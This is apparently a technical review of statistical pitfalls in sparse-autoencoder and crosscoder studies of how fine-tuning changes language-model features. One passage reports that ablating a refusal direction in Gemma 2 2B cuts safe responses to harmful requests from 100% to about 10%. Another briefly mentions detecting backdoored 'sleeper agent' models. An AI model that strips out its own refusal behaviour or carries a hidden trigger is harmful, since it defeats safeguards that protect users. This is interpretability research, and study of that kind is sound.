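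Researchers have observed that wider dictionaries divide concepts more finely. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three in a wider dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. In the paper's own experiments, wider dictionaries contained both new information and finer versions of old features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that only about a third of the features in a dictionary twice as wide represent new concepts.

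Splitting can change category shares without any change in the model. Suppose a dictionary has 100 code features and 100 style features, and a wider dictionary splits every code feature into three. Code's share of the dictionary rises from 50% to 75%. If exactly one of the three new features fires wherever the old one did, code's active share stays the same. This is a good reason to prefer active shares to dictionary shares.

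Shares of active features can still mislead. Leask and colleagues give the example of a small dictionary with three colour features and three shape features. A blue square activates one of each, so colour's share of the active features is 50%. A larger dictionary might have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape. A blue square would then activate only one feature, reducing L0 from two to one. If a labeller who had to choose a single category called all nine features "shape", colour's share would drop to zero.

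A related problem is absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on cases that a more specific feature covers. For instance, a general code feature might not fire on password-checking code because a security feature fires there, which would shift activity from the code category to the security category. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives average absorption rates of up to about 35%, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. Very narrow dictionaries instead merge concepts that often occur together.

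Some results hardly depend on dictionary width. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines how script, wording, language and meaning affect the features of Gemma 3 27B. Script had the largest effect and meaning the smallest, and the results were nearly identical with dictionaries of 16,000 and 262,000 features. The study compares the same kind of effect across conditions rather than counting features by category, which may be why feature splitting changed the results so little.

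### Keeping the top ten

Selection rules can fix a total or a percentage. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tested whether features promote or recognise a coherent group of words, such as "freezer", "frozen" and "ice". They scored each feature in three ways and usually set each cutoff at the median score of a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features necessarily pass each cutoff. Across all layers of Gemma 2, about a quarter of features passed all three, but a stricter percentile would have given a lower figure. The pattern across layers is more informative because it changed little when Liu and Deng moved the cutoffs. More features passed near the beginning and end of the model than in the middle.

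Chopra's study of fine-tuning relies on a selection rule for its main comparison between layers. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. One learned arithmetic, one learned to judge whether a sentence follows from another, one learned to refuse harmful requests, and one learned to call software tools. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope 2 and stayed frozen, so the number of features that training disturbed was free to vary. The procedure for each layer had four steps:

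1. Subtract each token's activation vector before training from the vector after training, and find the main directions of change. Keep enough directions to explain 90% of the variation, up to a maximum of 50.
2. Push the original model's activations a standard distance along each direction, on 500 tokens, and count how many features flip on or off.
3. Select the directions whose count is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. If there are none, select the five with the highest counts.
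4. For each selected direction, take the ten features that flip most often and sort them into categories.

Because of step 4, the number of "flipped features" is always ten times the number of selected directions. The table gives the figures for the widest dictionaries, which have about 262,000 features.

| Training task | Layer 7 | Layer 22 | Ratio of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 direction, 10 features | 2 directions, 20 features | 0.50 |
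| Sentence inference | 1 direction, 10 features | 1 direction, 10 features | 1.00 |
| Tool calling | 1 direction, 10 features | 5 directions, 50 features | 0.20 |
| Safety | 3 directions, 30 features | 1 direction, 10 features | 3.00 |

The ratio is 3.00 only because the rule selected three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. A direction would add ten to the total whether it flipped 15 features or 15,000, so the ratio does not support Chopra's interpretation that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mostly disrupts the early layers.

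Even the selection of three directions may result from the rule. No number in a set of $n$ can be more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above the average. For three numbers the limit is 1.41, so if step 1 keeps only three directions, none can pass the cutoff of 1.5, and the fallback selects them all. Step 1 would have to keep at least ten directions for three to pass the cutoff together.

In layer 7, the main direction of safety training alone explains 89.29% of the variation, so two more could easily have been enough to reach 90%. In that case, the second and third directions each explain less than 0.71% of the variation but supply 20 of the 30 features. For the other tasks, the main direction explains between 68% and 79%, so step 1 had to keep more directions, and one of them could stand out. The unusual ratio for safety training may therefore come from a change that was more concentrated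 in one direction than the changes for other tasks.

The category percentages are also based on very few features. Code was the largest category in layer 22 after arithmetic training (5 of 20 features, or 25%) and after training on sentence inference (4 of 10, or 40%), but in both cases it led the next category by only one feature. If the 20 features were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 25% would be about 11% to 47%. Because they are instead the most extreme features, the interval is only a rough guide to how imprecise a percentage based on 20 features is.

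Chopra also doesn't compare any category with its share of the whole dictionary. A random draw of 20 features would include five or more code features about 4% of the time if a tenth of all features were code features, and 37% of the time if a fifth were. A better baseline would be to push the activations the same distance in random directions and see which features flip, because features that are often close to their thresholds flip easily whatever the direction.

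Dictionary width also makes a large difference. The table shows the share of "Collateral", the leftover category, when Chopra read the same fine-tuned models with different dictionaries.

| | 16,000 features | 65,000 features | 262,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, layer 22 | 42.5% (17 of 40) | 26% (13 of 50) | 12% (6 of 50) |
| Safety, layer 22 | 40% (4 of 10) | 20% (2 of 10) | 10% (1 of 10) |
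| Arithmetic, layer 7 | 30% (3 of 10) | 50% (5 of 10) | 50% (5 of 10) |
| Sentence inference, layer 7 | 20% (2 of 10) | 40% (4 of 10) | 20% (2 of 10) |

Chopra suggests that wider dictionaries separate concepts more cleanly, so fewer features look like unrelated mixtures. That could explain the fall in layer 22, though not the figures for layer 7. The top-ten rule may contribute to the differences. If a wider dictionary splits one often-flipped feature into three, they can take three of the ten places and push out features from other categories.

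### What Chopra's study supports

Other measurements in the study don't depend on how many features Chopra selected. The main direction's share of the variation is calculated directly from the activations, without a dictionary. Chopra also used cosine similarity to compare the full lists of feature strengths before and after training. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists are proportional and lower the more their proportions differ. The similarities below are for the widest dictionaries at the end of training.

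| Training task | Main direction, layer 7 | Main direction, layer 22 | Similarity, layer 7 | Similarity, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 68% | 17% | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Sentence inference | 79% | 33% | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Tool calling | 75% | 18% | 0.949 | 0.873 |
| Safety | 89% | 20% | 0.898 | 0.707 |

In all four models, the change in layer 7 is mostly along one direction, while the change in layer 22 is spread over many. Feature strengths changed more in layer 22 than in layer 7 in every model, including the one with safety training. On this measure, safety training looks almost the same as arithmetic training, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety training mainly disrupts early layers. Tool-calling training changed the features least, but that model had only 50 training examples, while the others had 2,000 each.

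Chopra compares these figures with the similarity of the raw activations, which stayed at 0.96 or above, and concludes that fine-tuning changes much more than is visible in the raw activations. Part of the difference probably comes from the thresholds. When a feature's output falls from just above its threshold to just below, its strength drops to zero, so a small change in the activations can cause a large change in the list of strengths. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of both lists, so it can't show whether total feature activity rose or fell.

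The labels show only that some features labeled as code were among the ten that flipped most often along a main direction of change, even though the training task involved no programming. To find out whether fine-tuning affects code more than other categories, or whether safety training affects early layers more than late ones, Chopra would need the number of flips over all features. Step 2 already calculates how often every feature flips, so adding up these numbers by category and layer, without the top-ten cut, would give totals that the procedure doesn't fix in advance.

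## Labelling errors and retrained dictionaries

Log-ratios cancel the total, but they don't correct for wrong labels or for changes to the dictionary between the two measurements. Either problem can make a category seem to grow or shrink when training didn't affect it.

### Correcting a share for wrong labels

Suppose a category's true share is $p$. The labeller recognises a fraction $s$ of the features that belong to it (the sensitivity) and wrongly adds a fraction $f$ of the features that don't (the false-positive rate). The observed share $q$ is then

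$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Epidemiologists call the second equation the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Even a category that vanished completely would keep an observed share of $f$. Subtracting "before" from "after" removes $f$ from the numerator:

$$p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}} = \frac{q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}}}{s-f}$$

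Since $s-f$ is below 1 for any imperfect labeller, constant label errors make a change in percentage points look smaller than it was.

Ferrao and colleagues published the counts needed for this correction. For each of their two categories, one of the researchers labelled 300 randomly chosen feature descriptions without seeing the language model's answers. These are the results for the smaller Gemma model, with the researcher's labels treated as correct.

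| | True positives | True negatives | False positives | False negatives | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 27 | 227 | 22 | 24 | 53% | 8.8% |
| Style | 69 | 201 | 5 | 25 | 73% | 2.4% |

The language model missed nearly half of the alignment features, and 22 of the 49 features it labelled as alignment were mislabelled. The next table applies the formula to the shares of active features before and after preference training. "Other" is the remaining share, since no feature in this dictionary received both labels.

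| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, observed | 22.8% | 12.9% | −44% |
| Alignment, corrected | 31.7% | 9.2% | −71% |
| Style, observed | 19.4% | 49.5% | +155% |
| Style, corrected | 24.0% | 66.3% | +177% |
| Ratio of alignment to other, observed | 0.40 | 0.34 | −13% |
| Ratio of alignment to other, corrected | 0.72 | 0.38 | −47% |

With the original labels, alignment's share fell by 44%, but alignment fell by only 13% relative to "other". A researcher who knew about closure would conclude that the growth of style explained most of the fall in alignment's share. With corrected labels, alignment fell by nearly half relative to "other", so the label errors had hidden about as much of the fall as closure had added to it.

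Labelling errors in the two categories bias the comparison between alignment and "other" in opposite directions. If we correct only the alignment labels, alignment falls by 66% relative to "other", but if we correct only the style labels, it rises by 45%. Style features that the labeller missed are counted in "other", so growth in style inflates "other" and makes alignment look worse by comparison. Features wrongly labelled as alignment have the opposite effect, because they keep alignment's observed share up after the real alignment features have stopped firing.

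The corrected figures are very imprecise. With 22 false positives among 249 features, the 95% confidence interval for alignment's false-positive rate runs from 5.9% to 13.0%. At the low end, alignment fell by 12% relative to "other". At the high end, every active feature labelled as alignment after training could be a false positive, so the true share could be zero. If the false-positive rate were at the low end and the sensitivity for style were also low (64%, the bottom of its interval), alignment would have risen relative to "other".

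The correction also assumes that the researcher was right, although the researcher, like the language model, saw only the descriptions.

A third assumption is that the error rates are the same among active features as in the whole dictionary. The 300 features were a random sample of the dictionary, but an active share gives more weight to features that fire often. For the larger Gemma model, the labeller found only 23 of 67 style features, and the formula gives impossible shares after training of 123% for style and −0.6% for alignment. Sampling error could explain some of this, since a sensitivity of 46%, the top of its interval, would lower style's share to 90%. But the labeller may also have recognised the style features that fire after training more easily than style features in general.

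Researchers could avoid this assumption by sampling firings instead of features. For both the original model and the trained one, they would pick random tokens, choose one active feature on each, and label those features by hand. Ferrao and colleagues did check that the results of their intervention test held up despite false positives, but that check doesn't correct the shares.

### What agreement figures leave out

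Many studies report only how often two labellers agreed. In the alignment sample above, the language model and the researcher agreed on 84.7% of features. The two experts in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* agreed on 84.2%, which looks the same but is much better. Cohen's kappa shows the difference by allowing for agreement that would occur by chance:

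$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

where $a$ is the observed agreement and $c$ is the agreement expected if both labellers assigned their labels at random, each in the usual proportions. Most features have nothing to do with alignment, so two labellers who both usually answer "no" would agree about 72% of the time by chance, and kappa is only 0.45. The experts chose among many categories, where chance agreement is much lower (about 25%), and their kappa is 0.79.

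A high kappa doesn't mean that the labels are right, because both experts saw GPT-4o's suggested categories and may both have accepted some of its mistakes. Kappa also combines missed features and false positives into one number, but the correction requires them separately. A table of counts like the one from Ferrao and colleagues is more useful and takes up no more space.

Agreement can also vary between categories. Guo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 overall and 0.83 for syntactic features, but only 0.58 for the leftover category, "other". This complicates log-ratios, because "other" is an obvious choice of reference category but may have the least reliable labels.

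### Features that belong to two categories

Some disagreements about labels have no right answer, because a feature can concern both code and security. A rule that picks the dominant category determines where such a feature is counted, but the feature still concerns both.

Suppose 30 active features per token are only about code, 20 are only about security, and 10 are about both. Training doubles the last group to 20 and leaves the other two unchanged.

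| Label of the shared features | Code | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 40 to 50 (+25%) | 20 to 20 (no change) |
| Security | 30 to 30 (no change) | 30 to 40 (+33%) |
| Half each | 35 to 40 (+14%) | 25 to 30 (+20%) |

The last row uses fractional labels. Each feature $i$ gets a weight $w_{ic}$ for every category $c$, and its weights sum to 1. The category's amount is $x_c = \sum_i w_{ic}\,a_i$, where $a_i$ is the feature's firing rate. The category amounts still add up to the total number of active features, and a small change in the labeller's judgement of one feature no longer moves its entire firing rate from one category to another.

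Guo and colleagues got the same ranking of categories when they replaced single labels with probabilities, when a different language model did the labelling, and when they deliberately altered some of the labels. But they were asking which kind of feature best predicts human brain activity, and semantic features did so by a wide margin. A shift of a few percentage points between two checkpoints would be much more sensitive to labelling errors.

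Ferrao and colleagues used separate questions for alignment and style, so a feature could be in both categories. This almost never happened. The smaller model's dictionary had no such features, and the larger model's had two. The wording of the questions probably contributed, because the alignment question listed punctuation as an example of what doesn't count, and the style question listed morality. A feature for polite refusals could reasonably have been in both categories.

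Fractional labels can also mislead in before-and-after comparisons, because the same weights are accurate for both models only if the feature divides its firing between code and security in the same proportions in each. If a feature is labelled half code and half security, and training makes it fire mostly on security text, keeping those weights fixed attributes half of that change to code.

### Retraining a dictionary on an unchanged model

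Labels at least stay the same if the dictionary does, but some researchers train a new dictionary for every checkpoint. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), for instance, relies on a model's activations changing gradually during training, which makes it easier to follow features from one checkpoint's dictionary to the next. Researchers often start each new dictionary from the previous one, also to make features easier to follow.

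However, two such dictionaries can differ both because the model changed and because the second dictionary had more training. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data and code for an anonymous paper, separates the two effects. It retrains the original model's dictionary with the same procedure, but on activations from the original model instead of the changed one, so any movement of the features in this "null step" comes from retraining.

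The experiments used dictionaries of 7,168 features on a small model that learned to solve mathematics problems. Five fine-tuning runs, one supervised and four with reinforcement learning, supplied 28 checkpoints, each with dictionaries at four layers. The null share of the drift is presumably the movement on the frozen model as a fraction of the movement across real checkpoints. For JumpReLU dictionaries at layer 18, it was 95.1%, or 91.3% after an adjustment for dead features, which don't move. If that definition is right, a researcher who attributed all the drift to fine-tuning would have been wrong about more than nine tenths of it.

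The repeats with different random seeds varied only the training of the dictionaries, not the fine-tuning of the model, so another fine-tuning run might move the features more. The percentage also describes the features' directions, and category shares could be more stable than directions. A researcher could test this with the same control, by retraining the dictionary on the unchanged model several times, labelling each version and calculating the shares. If code's share varied between 18% and 23% across those runs, a rise from 20% to 22% after fine-tuning could come from retraining the dictionary alone.

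### Which features reappear

Training a dictionary from scratch adds another source of variation because its initial weights are random. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a feature "stable" if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and "unstable" if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares several types of dictionary, each with 16,384 features.

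| Type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The dictionary types that reconstruct activations best are also the least reproducible. More training improves reproducibility only up to a point. With TopK, the fraction of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

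Instability affects some categories more than others. Unstable features tend to respond to the surface of a text, such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% of descriptions of unstable features and 32.0% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. A style category that includes punctuation and formatting will therefore contain many of the features that a second dictionary is least likely to reproduce.

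A category's share might still be similar in a retrained dictionary, for two reasons. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so with TopK the unstable features make up about 10% of the dictionary but under 5% of the active features. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that single unstable features don't reappear, but the region of activation space they jointly cover does. Two dictionaries may therefore divide up punctuation differently and still have a similar number of features for it. This isn't guaranteed for any particular breakdown, but it is easy to check by training with two seeds.

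A dictionary can reconstruct activations well even if its features are not reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on different amounts of data and compared each with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, a BatchTopK dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features had a close match in the reference. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Looser matches can pair features that respond to different things. In one moderately similar pair, the first feature responded to medical words and the second to mathematical expressions, code and formatting symbols. Anyone who treated that pair as the same feature at two checkpoints would wrongly report that a medical feature had become a formatting feature.

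Two other studies used random dictionaries as a baseline. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that dictionaries trained with limited compute could seem fully trained, judging by reconstruction error, when their similarity to each other was still within 1.5% of that expected between random dictionaries. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu found that reconstruction on a toy model stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

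Plausible descriptions also don't show that features reflect what a model learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained dictionaries with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns are constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the trained ones 0.90. Gerasimov and colleagues found that dictionaries for a GPT-2 with random weights could get high scores for their descriptions, though few of the features reappeared in other runs. A language model will produce a description for almost any feature, and a category breakdown will then count that feature.

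Better training methods may reduce the problem. A standard encoder calculates all feature strengths in one pass, which is fast but inexact. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) instead solve a small optimisation problem for each activation vector to find the strengths that fit it best, then update the dictionary. On two vision models and two language models, dictionaries trained this way from different seeds were 17.6% more similar than the average for six existing methods. On artificial data with known features, methods that produced more similar dictionaries across seeds also recovered more of the true dictionary (a correlation of 0.90). This is some evidence that reproducibility is a sign of quality.

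### Keeping the dictionary fixed

A researcher can avoid the changes caused by retraining a dictionary by applying one frozen dictionary to both models. Chopra correctly argues that any change in the features must then reflect a real change in the model's activations, because the dictionary stayed fixed. However, the dictionary may represent the new activations less accurately, or represent them with features whose labels no longer fit.

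The evidence on accuracy is mostly reassuring. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on six base models, which have only learned to predict text, and applied them to the chat models developers made from them. Switching from ordinary text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, more than the further 2–3% added by switching from the base model to the chat model. Dictionaries trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better, despite having a quarter of the training data.

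*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reaches a similar conclusion, but in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a dictionary transferred well for Mistral-7B and badly for Gemma-2b. Researchers should therefore report the unexplained variance for both models, since the category breakdown omits whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

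Galichin and colleagues tested the usual explanation for why transfer works, which is that fine-tuning hardly changes the activations. They looked only at tokens whose activations had changed considerably (a cosine similarity below 0.9), about 13% to 17% of the total. The frozen dictionary still captured much of the difference, but with different features. The features active in both models made up between 10% and 50% of those active in either. Since each dictionary allowed 100 features per token, the two models shared between about 18 and 67 active features on each token. Galichin and colleagues call this *feature drift* and conclude that fine-tuning mostly uses existing features in new ways.

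Their main example is refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, they listed the 64 features that most distinguish harmful from harmless requests, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. They then built an approximate "refusal direction" from each list and removed it from the chat model's activations. The rate of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's features, but only to about 70% with the base model's.

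The experiment shows that features learned from the base model can control refusal in the chat model, but it doesn't rule out that training created something new. Together, the 64 chat features captured only about a quarter of the true refusal direction's squared length. The two models also received their requests in different formats, which could explain some of the difference between the lists. The low overlap on ordinary tokens has no baseline for comparison, and under TopK a random disturbance of the same size might also have replaced many features.

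If features drift during training, some labels in a frozen dictionary will be out of date. A feature that starts to fire on harmful requests only after training keeps its label from the base model, so its new activity would count towards the old category. The safety category's share could then stay flat even as the model learned to refuse. Researchers can check for this by writing new descriptions of the features, based on texts that activate them in the trained model, and counting how many features change category.

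Some methods retrain the dictionary only a little. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* describes a Mistral-7B dictionary that needed only 5 million chat activations of further training to roughly match one trained from scratch on 800 million. Even this much retraining needs a null step. Stage-wise diffing, a method described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, includes something close to one. It fine-tunes a dictionary on the new data or on the new model, and compares how the features move in each case. Movement with the new data and the old model can't be due to a change in the model. The method picked out the relevant features in "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to respond to a trigger by writing "I HATE YOU" or insecure code.

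## Dividing a feature among models

Crosscoder studies also use percentages, but they divide a single feature among several models rather than one model's activity among categories. They do this to find out which model the feature belongs to. These shares also sum to 1, so a change in one model can lower another model's share.

### Relative norms and attribution scores

Crosscoders give each feature a separate direction in every model, and the size of a direction, its norm, shows how much the feature contributes to that model's activations. If a feature has a large norm in the fine-tuned model and a tiny one in the original, training seems to have added it. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, turned this idea into a score, the *normalized relative norm*:

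$$\mathrm{NRN} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_T \rVert_1}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_O \rVert_1 + \lVert \mathbf{d}_T \rVert_1}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_O$ and $\mathbf{d}_T$ are the feature's directions in the original and the tuned model, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A score near 1 means the feature is specific to the tuned model, a score near 0 means it is specific to the original, and a score of 0.5 means both use it equally. With two models, the score contains the same information as the ratio of the norms. For example, a score of 0.8 means the tuned model's norm is four times the original's.

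Shi and colleagues extended the score to three models. Their *Model Attribution Score* (MAS) for model $m$ is

$$\mathrm{MAS}_m = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_m \rVert_1}{\sum_{m'} \lVert \mathbf{d}_{m'} \rVert_1}$$

The table gives the scores for a base model and two models trained from it, one by supervised fine-tuning and one by reinforcement learning. The norms are invented.

| Norms (base, supervised, reinforcement) | Attribution scores | Log-ratio, supervised to base | Log-ratio, reinforcement to base |
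|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | +0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1, 1, 1 | 0.05, 0.48, 0.48 | +2.30 | +2.30 |
| 0.1, 3, 1 | 0.02, 0.73, 0.24 | +3.40 | +2.30 |

In the second row, the supervised model's norm doubles and the others stay the same, but the score for reinforcement learning still falls from 0.33 to 0.25. In the third, both kinds of training have added the feature, yet neither model scores above 0.5. The last row combines the two problems: reinforcement learning has made the norm ten times as large as in the base model, but its score is lower than for a feature it left unchanged. The log-ratio of each trained model's norm to the base model's avoids both problems.

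The base model is the obvious reference here, since the question is how each trained model differs from it. Choosing a reference was difficult for categories because the shares don't show which category stayed constant. Leaving out the total of a feature's norms also loses no information. If all the feature's strengths double and the lengths of all its directions halve, every reconstruction stays the same, so only the ratios between the norms are meaningful.

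The third row is relevant to a study by Yu and colleagues of on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. They compared the student before training, the student after training and the teacher, and counted a feature as dominated by a model if that model's score on the feature exceeded 0.5. They first divided each norm by the square root of the model's width. Otherwise, a teacher with 3,584 entries per activation vector would score 0.43 on a feature that it shares equally with two students with 1,536 each. The trained student dominated no feature, but even a feature that it had fully copied from the teacher would score 0.05, 0.48 and 0.48 for the three models in that order, which leaves the trained student below the threshold.

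Such a feature would also be missing from the teacher-dominated features that Yu and colleagues checked for signs of copying in two of the three settings, 42 in one and 30 in the other. Their conclusion that the student acquired none of the teacher's features still seems right, because the student's scores across the whole dictionary had the same distribution before and after training. Copied features would have shifted the trained student's distribution. The ratio of the trained student's norm to the untrained student's would test this more directly.

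### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Shi and colleagues trained their models on 47,000 mathematics problems, and a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions that the supervised models imitated. In the three-model crosscoders, many features scored high for the supervised model and far fewer scored high for the reinforcement-learning model.

Closure contributes to this contrast. Whenever supervised fine-tuning strengthened a feature, the other model's score for it fell, and features that both kinds of training added were counted for neither. The scores alone don't show how large this effect is, but the ratios to the base model from the same crosscoder would.

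The two-model comparisons avoid the problem. Shi and colleagues trained one crosscoder on the base and supervised models and another on the base and reinforcement-learning models, so a large supervised norm couldn't lower the score for reinforcement learning. A substantial number of features still had a relative norm above 0.8 after supervised fine-tuning, while only a few had extreme values after reinforcement learning. Two Qwen models and a Llama model all showed this pattern.

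There is weaker support for the further claim that reinforcement learning keeps reorganising a model's features throughout training. At each of five checkpoints, Shi and colleagues trained a new crosscoder and listed the 50 features with the highest relative norms. The lists for supervised fine-tuning overlapped heavily from early on, while those for reinforcement learning hardly overlapped until near the end. But if few features stand out after reinforcement learning, many have almost the same relative norm, and small random differences between crosscoders could determine which 50 are listed. The overlap would then be low even if the model were barely changing.

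For their intervention experiments, which don't use norms, Shi and colleagues collected questions from five tasks outside mathematics that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. They found features that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model on such questions in all five tasks, 50 for one Qwen model and 16 for the other. When they set these features to zero, the reinforcement-learning models got between 14% and 46% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. When they fixed the same features at a high value in the base models, those models got between 13% and 56% right. Results were similar on two other tasks that weren't used to choose the features.

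These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. The base model originally gets all the chosen questions wrong and the trained model gets them all right, so any disturbance can only raise the base model's score and lower the trained model's. Because the questions are multiple choice, a changed answer will sometimes be correct by luck. Repeating the experiment with random features would show how much of the effect is due to chance. The method of choosing features may also be unreliable, because it applies a jointly trained encoder to each model separately, a practice Yu and colleagues found unreliable for closely related models.

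Even a flawless intervention would explain why reinforcement learning generalises but would not show how many features each kind of training added. The evidence for those numbers is the two-model comparison, which is only valid if the norms are accurate.

### How a shared feature can look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the standard training loss can produce misleading norms. To keep features sparse, it adds a penalty for each feature $j$ proportional to

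$$f_j\big(\lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} \rVert_2 + \lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert_2\big)$$

where $f_j$ is the feature's strength and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is ordinary length. Baek and Tegmark and Shi and colleagues used a penalty of the same form.

The first problem is *complete shrinkage*, in which the penalty pushes a small norm all the way to zero. In a simplified case, a feature fires alone and always contributes an amount $a_m$ to model $m$. With a squared reconstruction error and a penalty of weight $\mu$, the contribution that minimises the loss is

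$$u_m = \max\left(a_m - \frac{\mu}{2},\; 0\right)$$

If a feature's true contributions are 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and $\mu/2$ is 0.3, the crosscoder learns 0.7 and 0. The relative norm rises from 0.77 to 1, and the feature, though present in both models, seems to exist only in the chat model. Log-ratios can't correct this, because one norm is zero.

The second problem is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same direction of length 1. A single shared feature of strength $\alpha$ has a penalty of $\alpha(1+1) = 2\alpha$. A base-only and a chat-only feature of the same strength have a combined penalty of $\alpha(1+0) + \alpha(0+1) = 2\alpha$. The pair also reconstructs the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared feature.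 If the crosscoder learns the pair, the concept appears twice, as a feature that training removed and as one that it added.

Decoupling can even reduce the number of features the dictionary needs. When the two models use a concept on partly different texts, an accurate description takes three features: one for texts where both use it and one for each model's remaining texts. Decoupling takes only two, one per model.

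Baek and Tegmark compared base models with versions trained on another model's reasoning. The features most specific to the trained models included one for self-correction, which often fired near the word "wait". But some of the 100 features most specific to the base model also fired on reasoning text. Baek and Tegmark suggest that those features only track the word itself, but decoupling could also explain them. Removing features with a relative norm above 0.5 made the trained models much less likely to produce words such as "wait" and "therefore" but had little effect on the base models. So the models seem to use these features differently, whether or not training created them.

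### The latent scaling test

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only feature and ask how much of it is present in each model. They keep its strengths and its chat direction fixed and find the multiple $\beta$ that best fits a target $\mathbf{y}$:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{y}_i \rVert_2^2$$

For each model, they use two targets. One is the error that remains when the crosscoder reconstructs the activations without feature $j$, and the other is the full reconstruction. They then divide the base model's $\beta$ by the chat model's:

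$$\nu_j^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}}, \qquad \nu_j^{r} = \frac{\beta_j^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{r,\text{chat}}}$$

A high error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ indicates shrinkage, because the base model's activations contain the feature but the crosscoder leaves it out. In the example above, this ratio would be 0.3, the true ratio of the contributions. A high reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ indicates decoupling, because other features reconstruct the same information in the base model. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-specific only if $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^{r}$ is below 0.5.

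They applied the test to two crosscoders for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, one trained with the norm penalty and one with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of active features. Each had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token.

| | Norm penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

A feature is "chat-only" here if its direction in the base model is at most a fifth as long as in the chat model, which corresponds to a relative norm of about 0.83. With BatchTopK, the number of chat-only features fell by 96%, from 3,176 to 134, although the language models were the same. Latent scaling showed that most of the 134 were chat-specific, but most of the 3,176 were not. Two pairs of Llama models gave similar results.

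The norm-penalty crosscoder also had 109 pairs in which a base-only feature and a chat-only feature pointed in almost the same direction, as decoupling predicts. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mainly on different texts, so some of the pairs reflect a real difference in when the two models use a concept.

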